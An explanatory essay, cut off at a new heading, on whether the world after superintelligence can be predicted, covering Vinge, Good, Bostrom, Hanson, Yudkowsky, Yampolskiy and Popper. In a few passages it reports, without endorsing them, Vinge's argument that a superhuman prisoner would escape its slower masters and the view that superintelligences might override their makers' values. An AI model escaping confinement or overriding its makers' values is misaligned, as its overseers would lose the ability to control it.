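# Singularity skepticism: can the future after superintelligence be predicted, and should history constrain the forecasts?

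## What is the singularity, and what do its skeptics doubt?

The technological singularity is a hypothesized point at which technology changes human affairs so much that old models of the world stop working. Most writers who expect one think it will come through superintelligence, meaning a mind that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual activity. Some of them also claim that nobody living before the event can find out what the world will be like after it, however carefully they think. This is the unpredictability thesis, and a number of people who accept most of the other claims about the singularity reject it.

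Writers on both sides often fail to separate three questions: whether superintelligence will come, how fast it would change the world, and whether anyone can know anything about what follows. The history of the word "singularity" helps explain why.

### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well-behaved. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x approaches zero from above, and it is undefined at zero. In physics, the standard example is the center of a black hole, where the equations break down. An event horizon surrounds that center. Light cannot cross this boundary from the inside, so an outside observer cannot see what happens within it.

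The word entered talk about history through an obituary. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point after which life could not carry on in its familiar form. That is the whole of it, one sentence, with no mention of intelligent machines. It is not even clear which of the two mathematicians chose the word, since Ulam was summarizing a conversation. (Ulam also remembered von Neumann as a forecaster. Most of his guesses about the Second World War came true; the new calamity that he expected soon after it did not.)

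Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the idea back to the historian Henry Adams. In 1904, Adams derived a general "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled, and he later extended it to human thought.

I. J. Good, a statistician who worked at Oxford and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory, brought machines into the discussion. He began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the argument that made the paper famous, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design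 better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's premises don't specify how fast machines would improve, but a companion argument set out by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 does. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that machines as able as people then take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to four years, when speed would in theory become infinite. This result depends on the assumption that each doubling needs the same amount of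 thought. If each needs twice as much thought as the one before, the extra work cancels out the designers' extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and there is no explosion.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, first applied the older word "singularity" to Good's machine in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Socrates, 2012) reproduces the page. Vinge compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole. Fisher and Severini point out that he was more certain that the transition would happen than how it would happen. He thought no one could yet predict the technical route, and he did not think it mattered.

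Ten years later, Vinge gave the idea its standard form in a paper for a NASA symposium. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defined the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". It listed four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and he thought von Neumann had had only normal progress in mind. He thought normal progress alone would bring a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. He expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030, and said science fiction writers already faced "an opaque wall across the future".

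None of this requires any quantity to become infinite. Vinge himself said in a later lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), that the mathematical analogy refers to a place where some regularity is lost. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016) traces the metaphor to black holes, and an event horizon fits Vinge's wall better than the function 1/x does. So the objection that nothing in nature grows to infinity may be true, but it doesn't apply to most of the people it is aimed at.

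### Three claims under one name

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of the singularity, in order to have it properly examined. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open argument on an email list followed (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen, complained that "the singularity" covered at least three different things: extremely fast change, which he called Verticality; the arrival of superintelligence; and Unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If superintelligence arrived and change became extremely fast, but people had foreseen the result quite well, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or one that Vinge had misdescribed.

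Each of these claims can be true without the others. If factories built copies of themselves from plans that human engineers drew up, and output doubled every month, that would be Verticality. But no mind involved would be smarter than a person, and anyone who can compound a growth rate could estimate how many factories there would be in a year. If instead a machine could outthink every scientist alive but had to wait for experiments, building permits and harvests, and its makers knew exactly what it was trying to do, that would be superintelligence. But change would be slow, and its general direction would be predictable. Unpredictability is a claim about what people could know of a world with superintelligence in it, so it could be true even if change in that world were slow, or if nobody ever managed to build a superintelligence.

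Bostrom doubted Unpredictability even assuming the other two claims were right. He called it a very strong claim because it means that we cannot know what the later world will be like, not just that we know little about it. He added that if it were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could tell what present actions would lead to.

Anders Sandberg, who worked on the future of technology and later joined Bostrom's institute at Oxford, had drawn up a list of his own by then. His three versions overlap with Bostrom's claims without matching them:

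- **Transcension.** People turn into something completely different and unknowable, by augmenting themselves or by moving their minds into computers.
- **Inflection point.** Progress follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and begins to slow.
- **Prediction horizon.** There is a date after which the world gets too strange for people today to predict or understand much of it.

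The inflection point differs from the other versions because the acceleration ends. The usual equation for such a curve sets the growth rate of knowledge X to r(K − X)X, where K is the total there is to know and r sets the pace. Growth looks exponential while X is small, is fastest when X reaches half of K, and slows as X nears K. A person living shortly before the halfway mark would see much the same steepening that a believer in endless acceleration sees.

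Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, later counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, including infinite progress in finite time, which he thought few people, if any, found plausible. He sorted the meanings into three main groups, close to Bostrom's starting point: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence.

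Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known believer in the singularity, does not hold the unpredictability thesis in anything like Vinge's form. He argues from what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, under which any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but a new one takes over with a steeper curve, so overall growth stays exponential. As Fisher and Severini describe it, he starts the curve shortly after the Big Bang, puts the merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s, and continues to a time when intelligence has spread out from Earth and rearranged matter and energy throughout the universe to compute as well as possible. He is therefore forecasting events beyond the point where Vinge thought prediction fails. LessWrong, a forum and wiki where people have argued over these ideas for years, records the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's division of singularity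 thinking into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good). Yudkowsky complained that people recite the three as one doctrine even though they conflict. For example, extending a smooth curve past the arrival of superintelligence assumes that the old model still works there, which Vinge's thesis denies.

The term is still used loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that "we are now in the singularity", and described it as one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. Kurzweil could agree with most of that. It is hard to see what Altman's claim would mean in Vinge's sense, since Altman continued to offer models of what was happening.

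### What the skeptics doubt

Skeptics also differ among themselves. Fisher and Severini sort people in the debate by how much they think anyone can know. On one side are "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, consider this inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Fisher and Severini use Bostrom as an example of a weak transformationalist because he makes the outcome depend on continued technical progress and the feasibility of superintelligence, both of which he considers probable but not certain.

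Like the believers, weak skeptics want to predict technology over the long run, but they think the believers have the wrong model or the wrong rate. Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data went into Kurzweil's charts, is the clearest example. He holds that anything that grows under competition meets limits, so Kurzweil's exponential is the middle stretch of an S-curve. Kurzweil has replied that they differ only over how long the leveling-off will take. The dispute is narrower than it sounds, and Modis's forecasts can fail in the same way as Kurzweil's. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at about 72%. By the time Fisher and Severini wrote, the American figure was around 92% and still rising. Modis had offered the number as a rough estimate, but internet adoption should have suited his method, because a percentage has a ceiling by definition, while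 no one knows where the ceiling is for technology as a whole, or whether there is one.

Strong skeptics hold that nobody can make meaningful predictions about technology so far ahead, or at least that nearer questions deserve the attention. Fisher and Severini name the philosopher Margaret Boden, who described herself as a skeptic about such long-range thinking as well as about the singularity. They see something similar in the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years. They also count the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn as strong skeptics, which seems less apt. Searle objected that a machine does not understand anything merely by running a program. Someone could doubt for this reason that machine minds are possible and still make confident predictions about the technology of 2100.

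A reader learns very little from the word "skeptic" without knowing which of Bostrom's three claims the person doubts. Modis mainly disputes Verticality. Searle's argument concerns superintelligence, at least the kind made of silicon. Bostrom himself is one of the sharper critics of Unpredictability, even though this scheme classes him as a transformationalist.

Strong skeptics and believers in the unpredictability thesis agree that we cannot foresee the world after superintelligence, but for different reasons. Strong skeptics think long-range forecasts of technology are unreliable in general, because too much depends on discoveries and accidents that nobody can list in advance. On this view, the year 2100 would be hard to foresee even if no one ever built a thinking machine, and a forecast that superintelligence is coming is as shaky as a forecast of what it will do. Believers in the unpredictability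 thesis think foresight fails specifically when minds greater than ours arrive. They need it to work tolerably well until then, because otherwise they would have no grounds for saying that this limit exists, let alone that it is near. Strong skeptics, in turn, cannot consistently predict that the singularity will *not* happen, since they hold that nobody can predict technology so far ahead.

### Two ways of making a forecast

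Much of the argument between believers and skeptics is about how much weight to give past cases. Four terms from the study of forecasting come up often in this argument, and a simple example involving a student and an essay can explain them.

The student plans to finish her essay on Friday because she expects to spend two days reading, one outlining and two writing. This is the inside view, a forecast made by reasoning about the causes at work in the case at hand. Her roommate ignores the plan and asks how the last ten essays went. Eight were finished later than she had planned, typically by four days, so the roommate expects this one on Tuesday. This is the outside view, a forecast made from the statistics of past cases, setting aside the details of the present one. The ten essays are the reference class, the set of past cases used for the forecast, and eight in ten is the base rate of lateness,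 how often that outcome occurred in the set.

The roommate's method accounts for troubles that no plan lists, such as a cold or a missing library book. Its weakness is that the estimate depends on the choice of reference class. If only three of the ten essays were long research essays like this one, and all three were late, the base rate is 100%, but from only three cases. Counting the essays of everyone in the course would give a much larger sample, but it would include people who work differently. A closer match usually means fewer cases, and no formula determines how to balance similarity against sample size.

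If this essay is a light revision of one she has already written, the student is right to trust her plan, because her record on the other ten is a poor guide to this one. But she could probably have found a similar reason to trust her plan each of the eight times she was late.

Both ways of thinking appear in a single paragraph of Vinge's 1993 paper. Vinge took the inside view when he argued that computer hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve and that, if this continued, greater-than-human intelligence would follow within thirty years. He then cited the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Platt was taking the outside view, with earlier predictions about AI as the reference class. Vinge responded by naming calendar years, so that nobody could accuse him of continually pushing back the date. That made his forecast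 easier to check, but it gave Platt no reason to think it was different from the earlier ones.

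## Why would a greater intelligence make the future unpredictable?

Vinge gave dates only for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He used other arguments, most of them in the same 1993 paper, to claim that nobody can predict what happens after it. He combined several of these arguments, though they don't all support the same conclusion. Other people made stricter arguments, drawing on chess and the philosophy of science.

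### Faster minds

Vinge's first argument is about how fast different creatures solve problems. Animals adapt and even invent, he noted, but often no faster than natural selection works. A species tests thicker fur when some of its members happen to grow it and survive the winter. A person can think about the winter beforehand and make a coat. Vinge estimated that this ability lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He reasoned that if machines could test ideas this way far faster than brains do, the world would become as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

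In the email debate of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney added that machine simulations would be larger and more detailed than anything a human mind can manage. Hanson doubted that speed of thought sets the speed of progress, because progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had since become vastly faster without speeding it up much further.

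Even if Vinge is right about the speed, fast change isn't necessarily unpredictable, and he says little to connect the two. A film played at ten times the normal speed has the same ending. Speed does reduce how far ahead a forecaster can see in calendar time. Someone who can foresee technology tolerably well for ten years at the present pace could foresee it for about five weeks if everything ran a hundred times faster. That would be a serious loss, but it would be the ordinary difficulty of seeing far ahead, met sooner, and it gives no reason to expect a new kind of difficulty.

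### Different minds

Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a different kind. He did not base his argument for unpredictability on speed.

He illustrated the weak form while arguing against plans to keep a superhuman machine confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. One hour for the masters would be 114 years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. To illustrate the strong form, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight.

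In 1998 he put uploads, human minds copied into computers, in the weak class if the only change is that they run faster. They would seem superhuman to outsiders, but even immortal uploads would stay within the limits of the original blueprint.

Weak superhumanity gives little support to the unpredictability thesis. An uploaded engineer would still want the sorts of things people want and would produce drawings that other engineers could read, even if there were too many to get through. Vinge thought that many speculations about superintelligence assumed this type of mind, and that better guesses would come from thinking about the strong type. He guessed that strongly superhuman minds would communicate at widely varying bandwidths, some far beyond speech or writing, that they could copy and merge pieces of a self, and that their self-awareness would grow or shrink to suit the problem. He concluded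 that the new era would not fit the classical frame of good and evil, which assumes isolated, unchanging minds. Vinge gave this fairly specific description even though he held that nobody could foresee what such a world would be like.

The dog example shows that speed cannot make up for a missing ability, but not that people are missing one. Dogs have no language and cannot write anything down, whereas a person who can't hold a whole problem in mind can work through it in pieces on paper and pass the rest on to someone else. There may be a level of thought that exceeds human thought in the way human thought exceeds a dog's, but that is the point in dispute.

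Hanson pressed this objection in 1998, arguing that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this, only points that gave him an intuition the other way. He had even come to find it more plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, with an enormous unconscious apparatus beneath it. Such a creature would be a lot like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

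### Goldfish and science fiction writers

Vinge's best-known comparison involves a goldfish. In Orban's 2008 interview, *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that a goldfish could not understand what the two men were doing that afternoon. Elsewhere he said that if a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, people could explain it to him in a day or two and he would probably have a very good time, but nobody could explain it to the goldfish.

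The claim is more careful when put as a contrast with Twain than as the metaphor of an event horizon. Vinge granted that earlier inventions had many consequences that nobody expected. He thought the difference would be that people could not make sense of the consequences even after they had happened.

The comparison assumes that the gap between a superintelligence and a person would be about as wide as the gap between a person and a fish. No measurement supports this, and Vinge wavered between animals, writing in 1998 of "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)". The choice matters because a chimpanzee can learn a good deal about its keeper's habits. Prediction also doesn't require much understanding. A goldfish that swims to the surface when its owner comes near has correctly anticipated the owner's behavior without understanding the owner's job, language or reasons. Finney made a similar point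 about butterflies, which know enough about people to keep away from them.

Vinge's evidence that prediction had already hit a wall came from his own profession. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, had once been able to set those stories millions of years ahead. By 1993, he reported, their most careful extrapolations became unknowable in the near future, and even a civilization spread over several planets seemed to belong to the posthuman era. These writers had relevant experience and good reason to wish they could see further. But their difficulty was in telling stories. A plot needs characters whose choices a reader can follow, and a novelist has trouble inventing the thoughts of someone far cleverer. An engineer estimating only how much energy such a civilization would use does not have that problem.

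In notes he added in 2003, Vinge wrote that science fiction authors have a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or for keeping them safely away from the plot. Some authors wrote about such machines anyway, and Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* listed published fiction for several singularity scenarios, including Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* for a slow transition. So writers could imagine these worlds, but nobody knows whether they imagined them correctly.

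### The chess argument

The novelist's trouble with clever characters has an exact counterpart in chess. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Expected Creative Surprises*, imagined playing against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. If Yudkowsky could tell exactly where Kasparov would move on each turn, he could play at least as well as Kasparov. On his own turn he would ask where Kasparov would move in his place, and then move there. But he doesn't play that well, so he cannot predict all of Kasparov's moves. (Predicting them exactly would actually take more than equal skill, because he would also have to foresee Kasparov's mistakes.)

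The argument is sound if the predictor works without help, can predict the move in any position, and gets the answer in time to use it. But it proves only that a weaker player cannot predict *every* move of a stronger one. Many individual moves are easy to predict. For example, when Kasparov has only one legal move, anyone who knows the rules can name it.

A weaker chess player who can't predict a stronger player's exact moves can still estimate how likely different moves are. Yudkowsky, who played about two games a year, thought Kasparov was more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the pawn in front of the king's knight. He was also confident that Kasparov would not make a move that allowed immediate checkmate. He was less sure that Kasparov would never expose his queen, because a sacrifice might have a reason that a weak player misses.

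A forecast can be well calibrated and still be useless. Forecasters call a set of probabilities well calibrated if the things labeled 10% likely happen about one time in ten. If Kasparov has 37 legal moves, a person who gives each of them a chance of 1 in 37 is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which move he will choose. A skilled forecaster gives more informative probabilities that are still well calibrated.

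Yudkowsky could also confidently predict that Kasparov would win. To show how odd this combination is, he imagined a computer that chooses its moves at random, using the odds he would give for Kasparov's move in each position, so that his forecast for any given turn is the same for both players. Yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. If the computer makes a move he thought very unlikely, it has probably blundered, but if Kasparov makes the same move, Yudkowsky has probably overlooked something.

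Strictly speaking, these beliefs are inconsistent. The odds for every move in every position determine the odds of every complete game, so two opponents with identical odds for their moves should have identical chances of winning. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he can hold both beliefs only because he can't work out all the possible games. He knows that Kasparov is very good, but he can't turn that knowledge into better odds for particular moves.

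A companion post, Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), explains why he can predict the result. He knows what Kasparov is trying to do and has reason to think Kasparov can do it. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport in a strange city can't predict a single turn, but he knows they will arrive. A reader named Richard commented that this is neither strange nor peculiar to intelligence. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C knows how warm the room will be without knowing when the heating will switch on. He seems to be right that the same kind of prediction works for systems that don't think. It requires knowing what result a system works toward and having reason to expect that it will succeed.

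The article *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, applies the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers had built a better player than themselves, so they couldn't predict its exact moves, but they still knew that it would try to win. The article calls being less sure of a clever agent's actions and surer of where they lead "Vingean uncertainty", a concept that is incompatible with Vinge's own strongest claim.

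A greater intelligence is easier to predict in chess than it would be in the wider world, because the rules of chess are complete and everyone knows the goal. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) noted that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but does know that the program won't knock the board over. A superintelligence would act in a world whose rules people only partly know. It might succeed by using facts about physics or human psychology that no human has discovered, and people might not recognize that its plan was good even if they saw it in advance.

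Someone who knew a superintelligence's goal could still expect it to reach that goal. Without knowing the goal, they would be like a chess spectator who can't predict the result from a player's skill because they don't know whether the players are trying to win or to lose. The chess argument therefore supports a serious kind of unpredictability when the goal is unknown. Whether people could know the goal of a machine they had built is a separate question.

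### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the chess argument into a general proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, set out to show that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its final goals. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
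2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof's first step does not specify whether a person can predict some of a superintelligence's decisions or all of them. Predicting that it will answer "four" when asked for two plus two does not make a person as smart as it is. The contradiction follows only if the person can predict every decision, so the proof shows only that the person will fail to predict at least one. The later journal version, which *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) cites, makes this limit explicit in its title with the phrase "Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent".

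The second step also holds only if the predictor works unaided. If a chess program has no random element, its programmers can predict every move by running another copy on the same positions. They can also play as well as the program by using the copy, but this doesn't make them better chess players. So the proof limits what people can predict in their own heads, and applies less to what they could predict with the help of machines.

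A more serious problem for the unpredictability thesis is that the proof doesn't require the smarter party to be superhuman. It shows equally well that a chess pupil can't predict a master's every move. People have always lived among others smarter than themselves, and this did not make the future unknowable. The proof also doesn't show that a superintelligence would be much harder to predict than a smarter human. Yampolskiy suggests that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence, which would have that result, but he offers this as a simple heuristic.

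Yampolskiy also points to two results from computer science. Rice's theorem establishes that no single procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behavior. Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility is the idea that the only way to learn what some processes do is to run them. Both apply to unintelligent programs as well as intelligent ones, so neither links unpredictability to intelligence. Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out analyzing a particular program, and engineers do prove things about individual programs. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable if one ignores the small-scale details.

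His conclusions are more modest than the word "proof" might suggest. He accepts that statistical forecasts can beat chance, and he infers that AI can be made safer but not perfectly safe. He ends by predicting that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals, whatever their final goals. That prediction may be wrong, but someone who accepted the unpredictability thesis could not consistently make it.

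### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper was writing about what he called historicism, not thinking machines. Historicism is the belief that someone who finds the laws of history can predict its next stages, and he took Marxism to be an example. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he wrote that he had refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". *Can we predict the future course of history?* lays out the argument: the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of human history.

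An article in Mises Wire identifies the second premise as the key step. Popper defended it by arguing that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. Anyone who had predicted the whole theory of relativity in 1890 would have discovered it then. The chess argument has the same form, because anyone who foresees exactly what a clever person will come up with has already come up with it.

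People can sometimes know that a discovery is coming, and a fair amount about what it will be, before anyone has made it. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev predicted an unknown element with an atomic weight of about 68, though he could not have said who would find it or how. Four years later a French chemist found gallium, which has an atomic weight of 69.7.

Popper's conclusion is also broader than his premises. New knowledge can strongly influence history without affecting every part of it, and forecasts about the rest may still be correct. He recognized this and limited the result to historical developments to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. He still allowed predictions, such as those economists make, of what will happen under stated conditions.

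Popper's argument seems to prove too much when applied to superintelligence. If it makes the world after superintelligence unknowable, it made 1900 unknowable in the same sense to anyone living in 1800. Yet an insurer in 1800 could price a policy that would pay out decades later, without any idea that anesthesia and the germ theory of disease were on the way. The argument describes a limit on prediction that people have always lived with, not a point beyond which nothing can be predicted.

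Popper's argument, like the strong skeptics' view, counts against predicting the arrival of superintelligence as well as its effects. Popper also applied it to calculating machines, so by his argument a superintelligence could not foresee its own discoveries either, and the unpredictability would not be due to limited human intelligence.

A believer could repair the argument by bringing in speed. If machines made a century's worth of discoveries in a year, predicting the next year would be about as hard as predicting 1900 was in 1800. This is perhaps the best case for unpredictability that doesn't rely on comparisons with animals. But it establishes only a difference of degree, which depends on how fast knowledge grows. A superintelligence that added to knowledge slowly would make the future no harder to predict than it is now.

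### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

Part of the confusion arises because "singularity" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Nobody may be able to predict the steps toward a future, even if it is clear where they lead, as with the drive to the airport. The chess argument and Yampolskiy's proof establish that a superintelligence would be unpredictable in this sense, and critics of Vinge's thesis can accept that and still reject the thesis.

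People may instead understand the possible futures without knowing which will happen. In a game between two equally good players, a spectator who understands everything on the board still can't say who will win. Similarly, an observer couldn't say how the future would turn out if nobody had settled a superintelligence's goals. But giving an outcome a 30% chance is still a forecast, and new evidence can raise or lower that probability.

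A third possibility, illustrated by the goldfish, is that people couldn't understand the future even if somebody showed it to them. This is different from being unable to predict it. A novice can correctly predict that they will lose to Kasparov without ever understanding how it happened. With roulette, by contrast, people understand how the wheel works but can't predict the next number.

Finally, a future may be unknowable in principle, so that nobody could justify even rough odds about it beforehand. This is the unpredictability thesis, and it does not follow from the other senses, even when all three apply. People could not know the details, be unsure of the outcome and be baffled by much of what they saw, and still have good reason to believe that the machines would need energy.

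Vinge's wording alternated between the last two senses. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he described things beyond the singularity as "completely unknowable". By 1998 he was defending the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past, though his intuition still favored the strong version. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", but noted that he still liked to use the word. Some years later, Vinge told Blaschke in an interview that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. His comparisons with dogs and goldfish, if they work, support the milder 1998 wording.

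## What could still be predicted about a world with superintelligence?

In 1998, Hanson organized a debate on Vinge's essay. Several commenters criticized the unpredictability thesis and also made predictions about the world after superintelligence, or explained how someone could make them.

### Bostrom's tracks

Bostrom objects that the thesis would leave nobody with a reason to steer toward a good outcome. This doesn't show that the thesis is false, but someone who thinks nobody can know anything about the later world has no grounds for preferring one design of superintelligence to another. They could still want to delay it, because they know roughly what another year of the present world is worth, but they couldn't say that the delay would make the later world better. Vinge himself didn't act on this strong version of the thesis. He wrote that if superhuman minds arrived gradually, speculating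 about what they might be like would be "a matter of life and death".

Bostrom went on to make predictions of his own. He expected a superintelligence to colonize space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, so that the settled region would be a growing sphere. If several independent agents competed, he expected ordinary economic reasoning to predict part of what they did. His most ambitious proposal was the "track hypothesis", which goes roughly like this:

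1. People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence what it values.
2. A superintelligence does not change its most fundamental values merely because it is clever.
3. Its technology will let it arrange the world to suit those values.
4. So the world will settle into whatever state contains the most of what the superintelligence values.

Bostrom called such a state an attractor, and the course of events leading to it a track. On this view, a forecaster should list the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, and treat each one as a hypothesis about the far future. If its makers care only about pleasure, for example, the machine will gradually turn matter into whatever produces the most pleasure. (Bostrom also imagined a superintelligence whose sole purpose is to make park benches. He saw nothing implausible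 in such a mind, but he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one.)

Like the drive to the airport, this prediction covers the outcome but not the route. Bostrom admitted that it might be hard to identify which physical arrangement contains the most of a given value, and that people might have no idea what living in it would feel like. He thought posthuman experience could be as incomprehensible to people as human experience is to goldfish, but that people could still predict many aspects of posthuman behavior.

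The first step is weaker than it looks because Bostrom's forecast excludes machines with unintended values, which he treated as the result of a serious mistake. If designers can't reliably give a machine the values they intend, their own values are a poor guide to the future. The fourth step requires a single superintelligence, or several that agree. Two with different values might fight or strike a bargain, and the resulting world might not be the best one by either's standards.

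Yudkowsky, who also took part in the debate, rejected the second step. He argued that superintelligences would be better than people at working out what is truly good, and more likely to act on it. If so, the outcome would be the same whatever their makers wanted. Bostrom thought a tendency to rebel in favor of a worthier goal was at most a law of human psychology, not of minds in general. In 1998 Yudkowsky also held that evolution, everyday physics and game theory would no longer be guides to what happened next. His answer to the question of what life would be like after the singularity was "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Ten years later he used chess to argue that people can predict what outcome a clever mind will reach if they know its goal, which is much closer to Bostrom's position.

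### Wall or fog

Hanson mainly objected to comparing humans trying to understand a superintelligence with goldfish trying to understand humans. He argued that one mind's ability to understand another depends on whether it can think abstractly at all and on how much it knows about minds in general. A goldfish can't think abstractly, so nobody can explain anything to it. But Hanson noted that even some very stupid computer programs can take in almost any idea if someone spells it out in enough detail. He considered general language, which humans already have, the most important recent step in evolution, and he saw no reason to expect another step of that kind above humans.

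Damien Sullivan, another commenter, argued that people seem able to act as universal Turing machines, idealized computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. The gap between a person and a superintelligence would then be like the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. A difference in kind would be more like the gap between a wristwatch and a computer, and Sullivan thought only faith supported the belief in such a gap between humans and a superintelligence.

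The condition about time and memory is a problem, because someone with a pencil could in principle work through a large program but would die long before finishing. *Re: The Singularity*, a July 1998 message from an earlier email discussion, concedes this with the example of an old processor trying to break codes that a much newer one changes every day. The old processor could eventually break each code, but only after it was out of date. Much later, DragonGod, in *why do people think humans are stupid*, asked other LessWrong users whether an AI could think a thought that no human could ever understand. Some replied that the answer has no practical importance, because a large enough advantage in quantity could be just as dangerous. This seems right, and it applies to forecasting too, because an explanation can't help anyone predict events if it takes longer to follow than the events take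 to happen.

Hanson's partial answer was that individuals can handle only so much complexity, but humanity as a whole has no such limit. Groups already understand things that none of their members do. Dividing up the work helps when a problem is merely large, but it helps less when time is short, because the members have to explain their parts to one another.

The goldfish comparison also requires a scale for measuring the distance between minds. The writer Kevin Kelly later argued on his site The Technium that intelligence is not a single dimension. In *Comments on General, Artificial, and Super-Intelligence*, Pinker considered the general intelligence behind IQ scores irrelevant to AI because it measures differences within the narrow human range. If they are right, it means little to say that a superintelligence would be as far above people as people are above goldfish. It could still be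 better than people at every mental task.

Finney (1998) accepted the comparison with lower animals but thought people could still reach simple conclusions about posthumans without coming close to following their thoughts. Insects probably don't understand anything, he wrote, so it is no surprise that they don't understand people. But their instincts amount to a model of the world, which can be judged by how well it predicts people in its own terms. A butterfly's model represents a person as a large animal to avoid, which is a good prediction because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and roaches have models good enough to let them live off people, often to people's detriment.

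A roach's instincts anticipate some of what people do, which answers the claim that a lesser mind can predict nothing about a greater one. But the example gives less reason to expect that people could make the predictions that matter most. Evolution fitted the roach's instincts to what people had done in the past, and those instincts fail when people do something new, such as inventing an insecticide. People would have no long record of living beside superintelligences to learn from, though unlike roaches, they can reason about something before it happens.

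Hanson concluded that there was no sharp horizon. In his view foresight fades into "a fog of possibilities", as it always has. The difference matters in practice because nobody tries to see through a wall, whereas a person in fog can still make out large objects, and better instruments help. Hanson's worry was that the word "unknowable" had stopped clever people from trying. (Sandberg had compared it to believers who end an inquiry by citing the will of God.)

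Another participant, Michael Lorrey, pointed out that the observer might change too. If people enhanced their own minds, they would see further at each stage, and the singularity would always lie ahead of them, like a horizon. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human might see it that way, but he still disliked the word "horizon" because it implies that the same person is there before and after. He wrote that a four-cell embryo becomes a child, but the change is so great that it seems wrong to describe it as a journey over a horizon. Lorrey's point is therefore of little use to today's forecasters, who have to predict with unenhanced minds.

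### What physics and mathematics rule out

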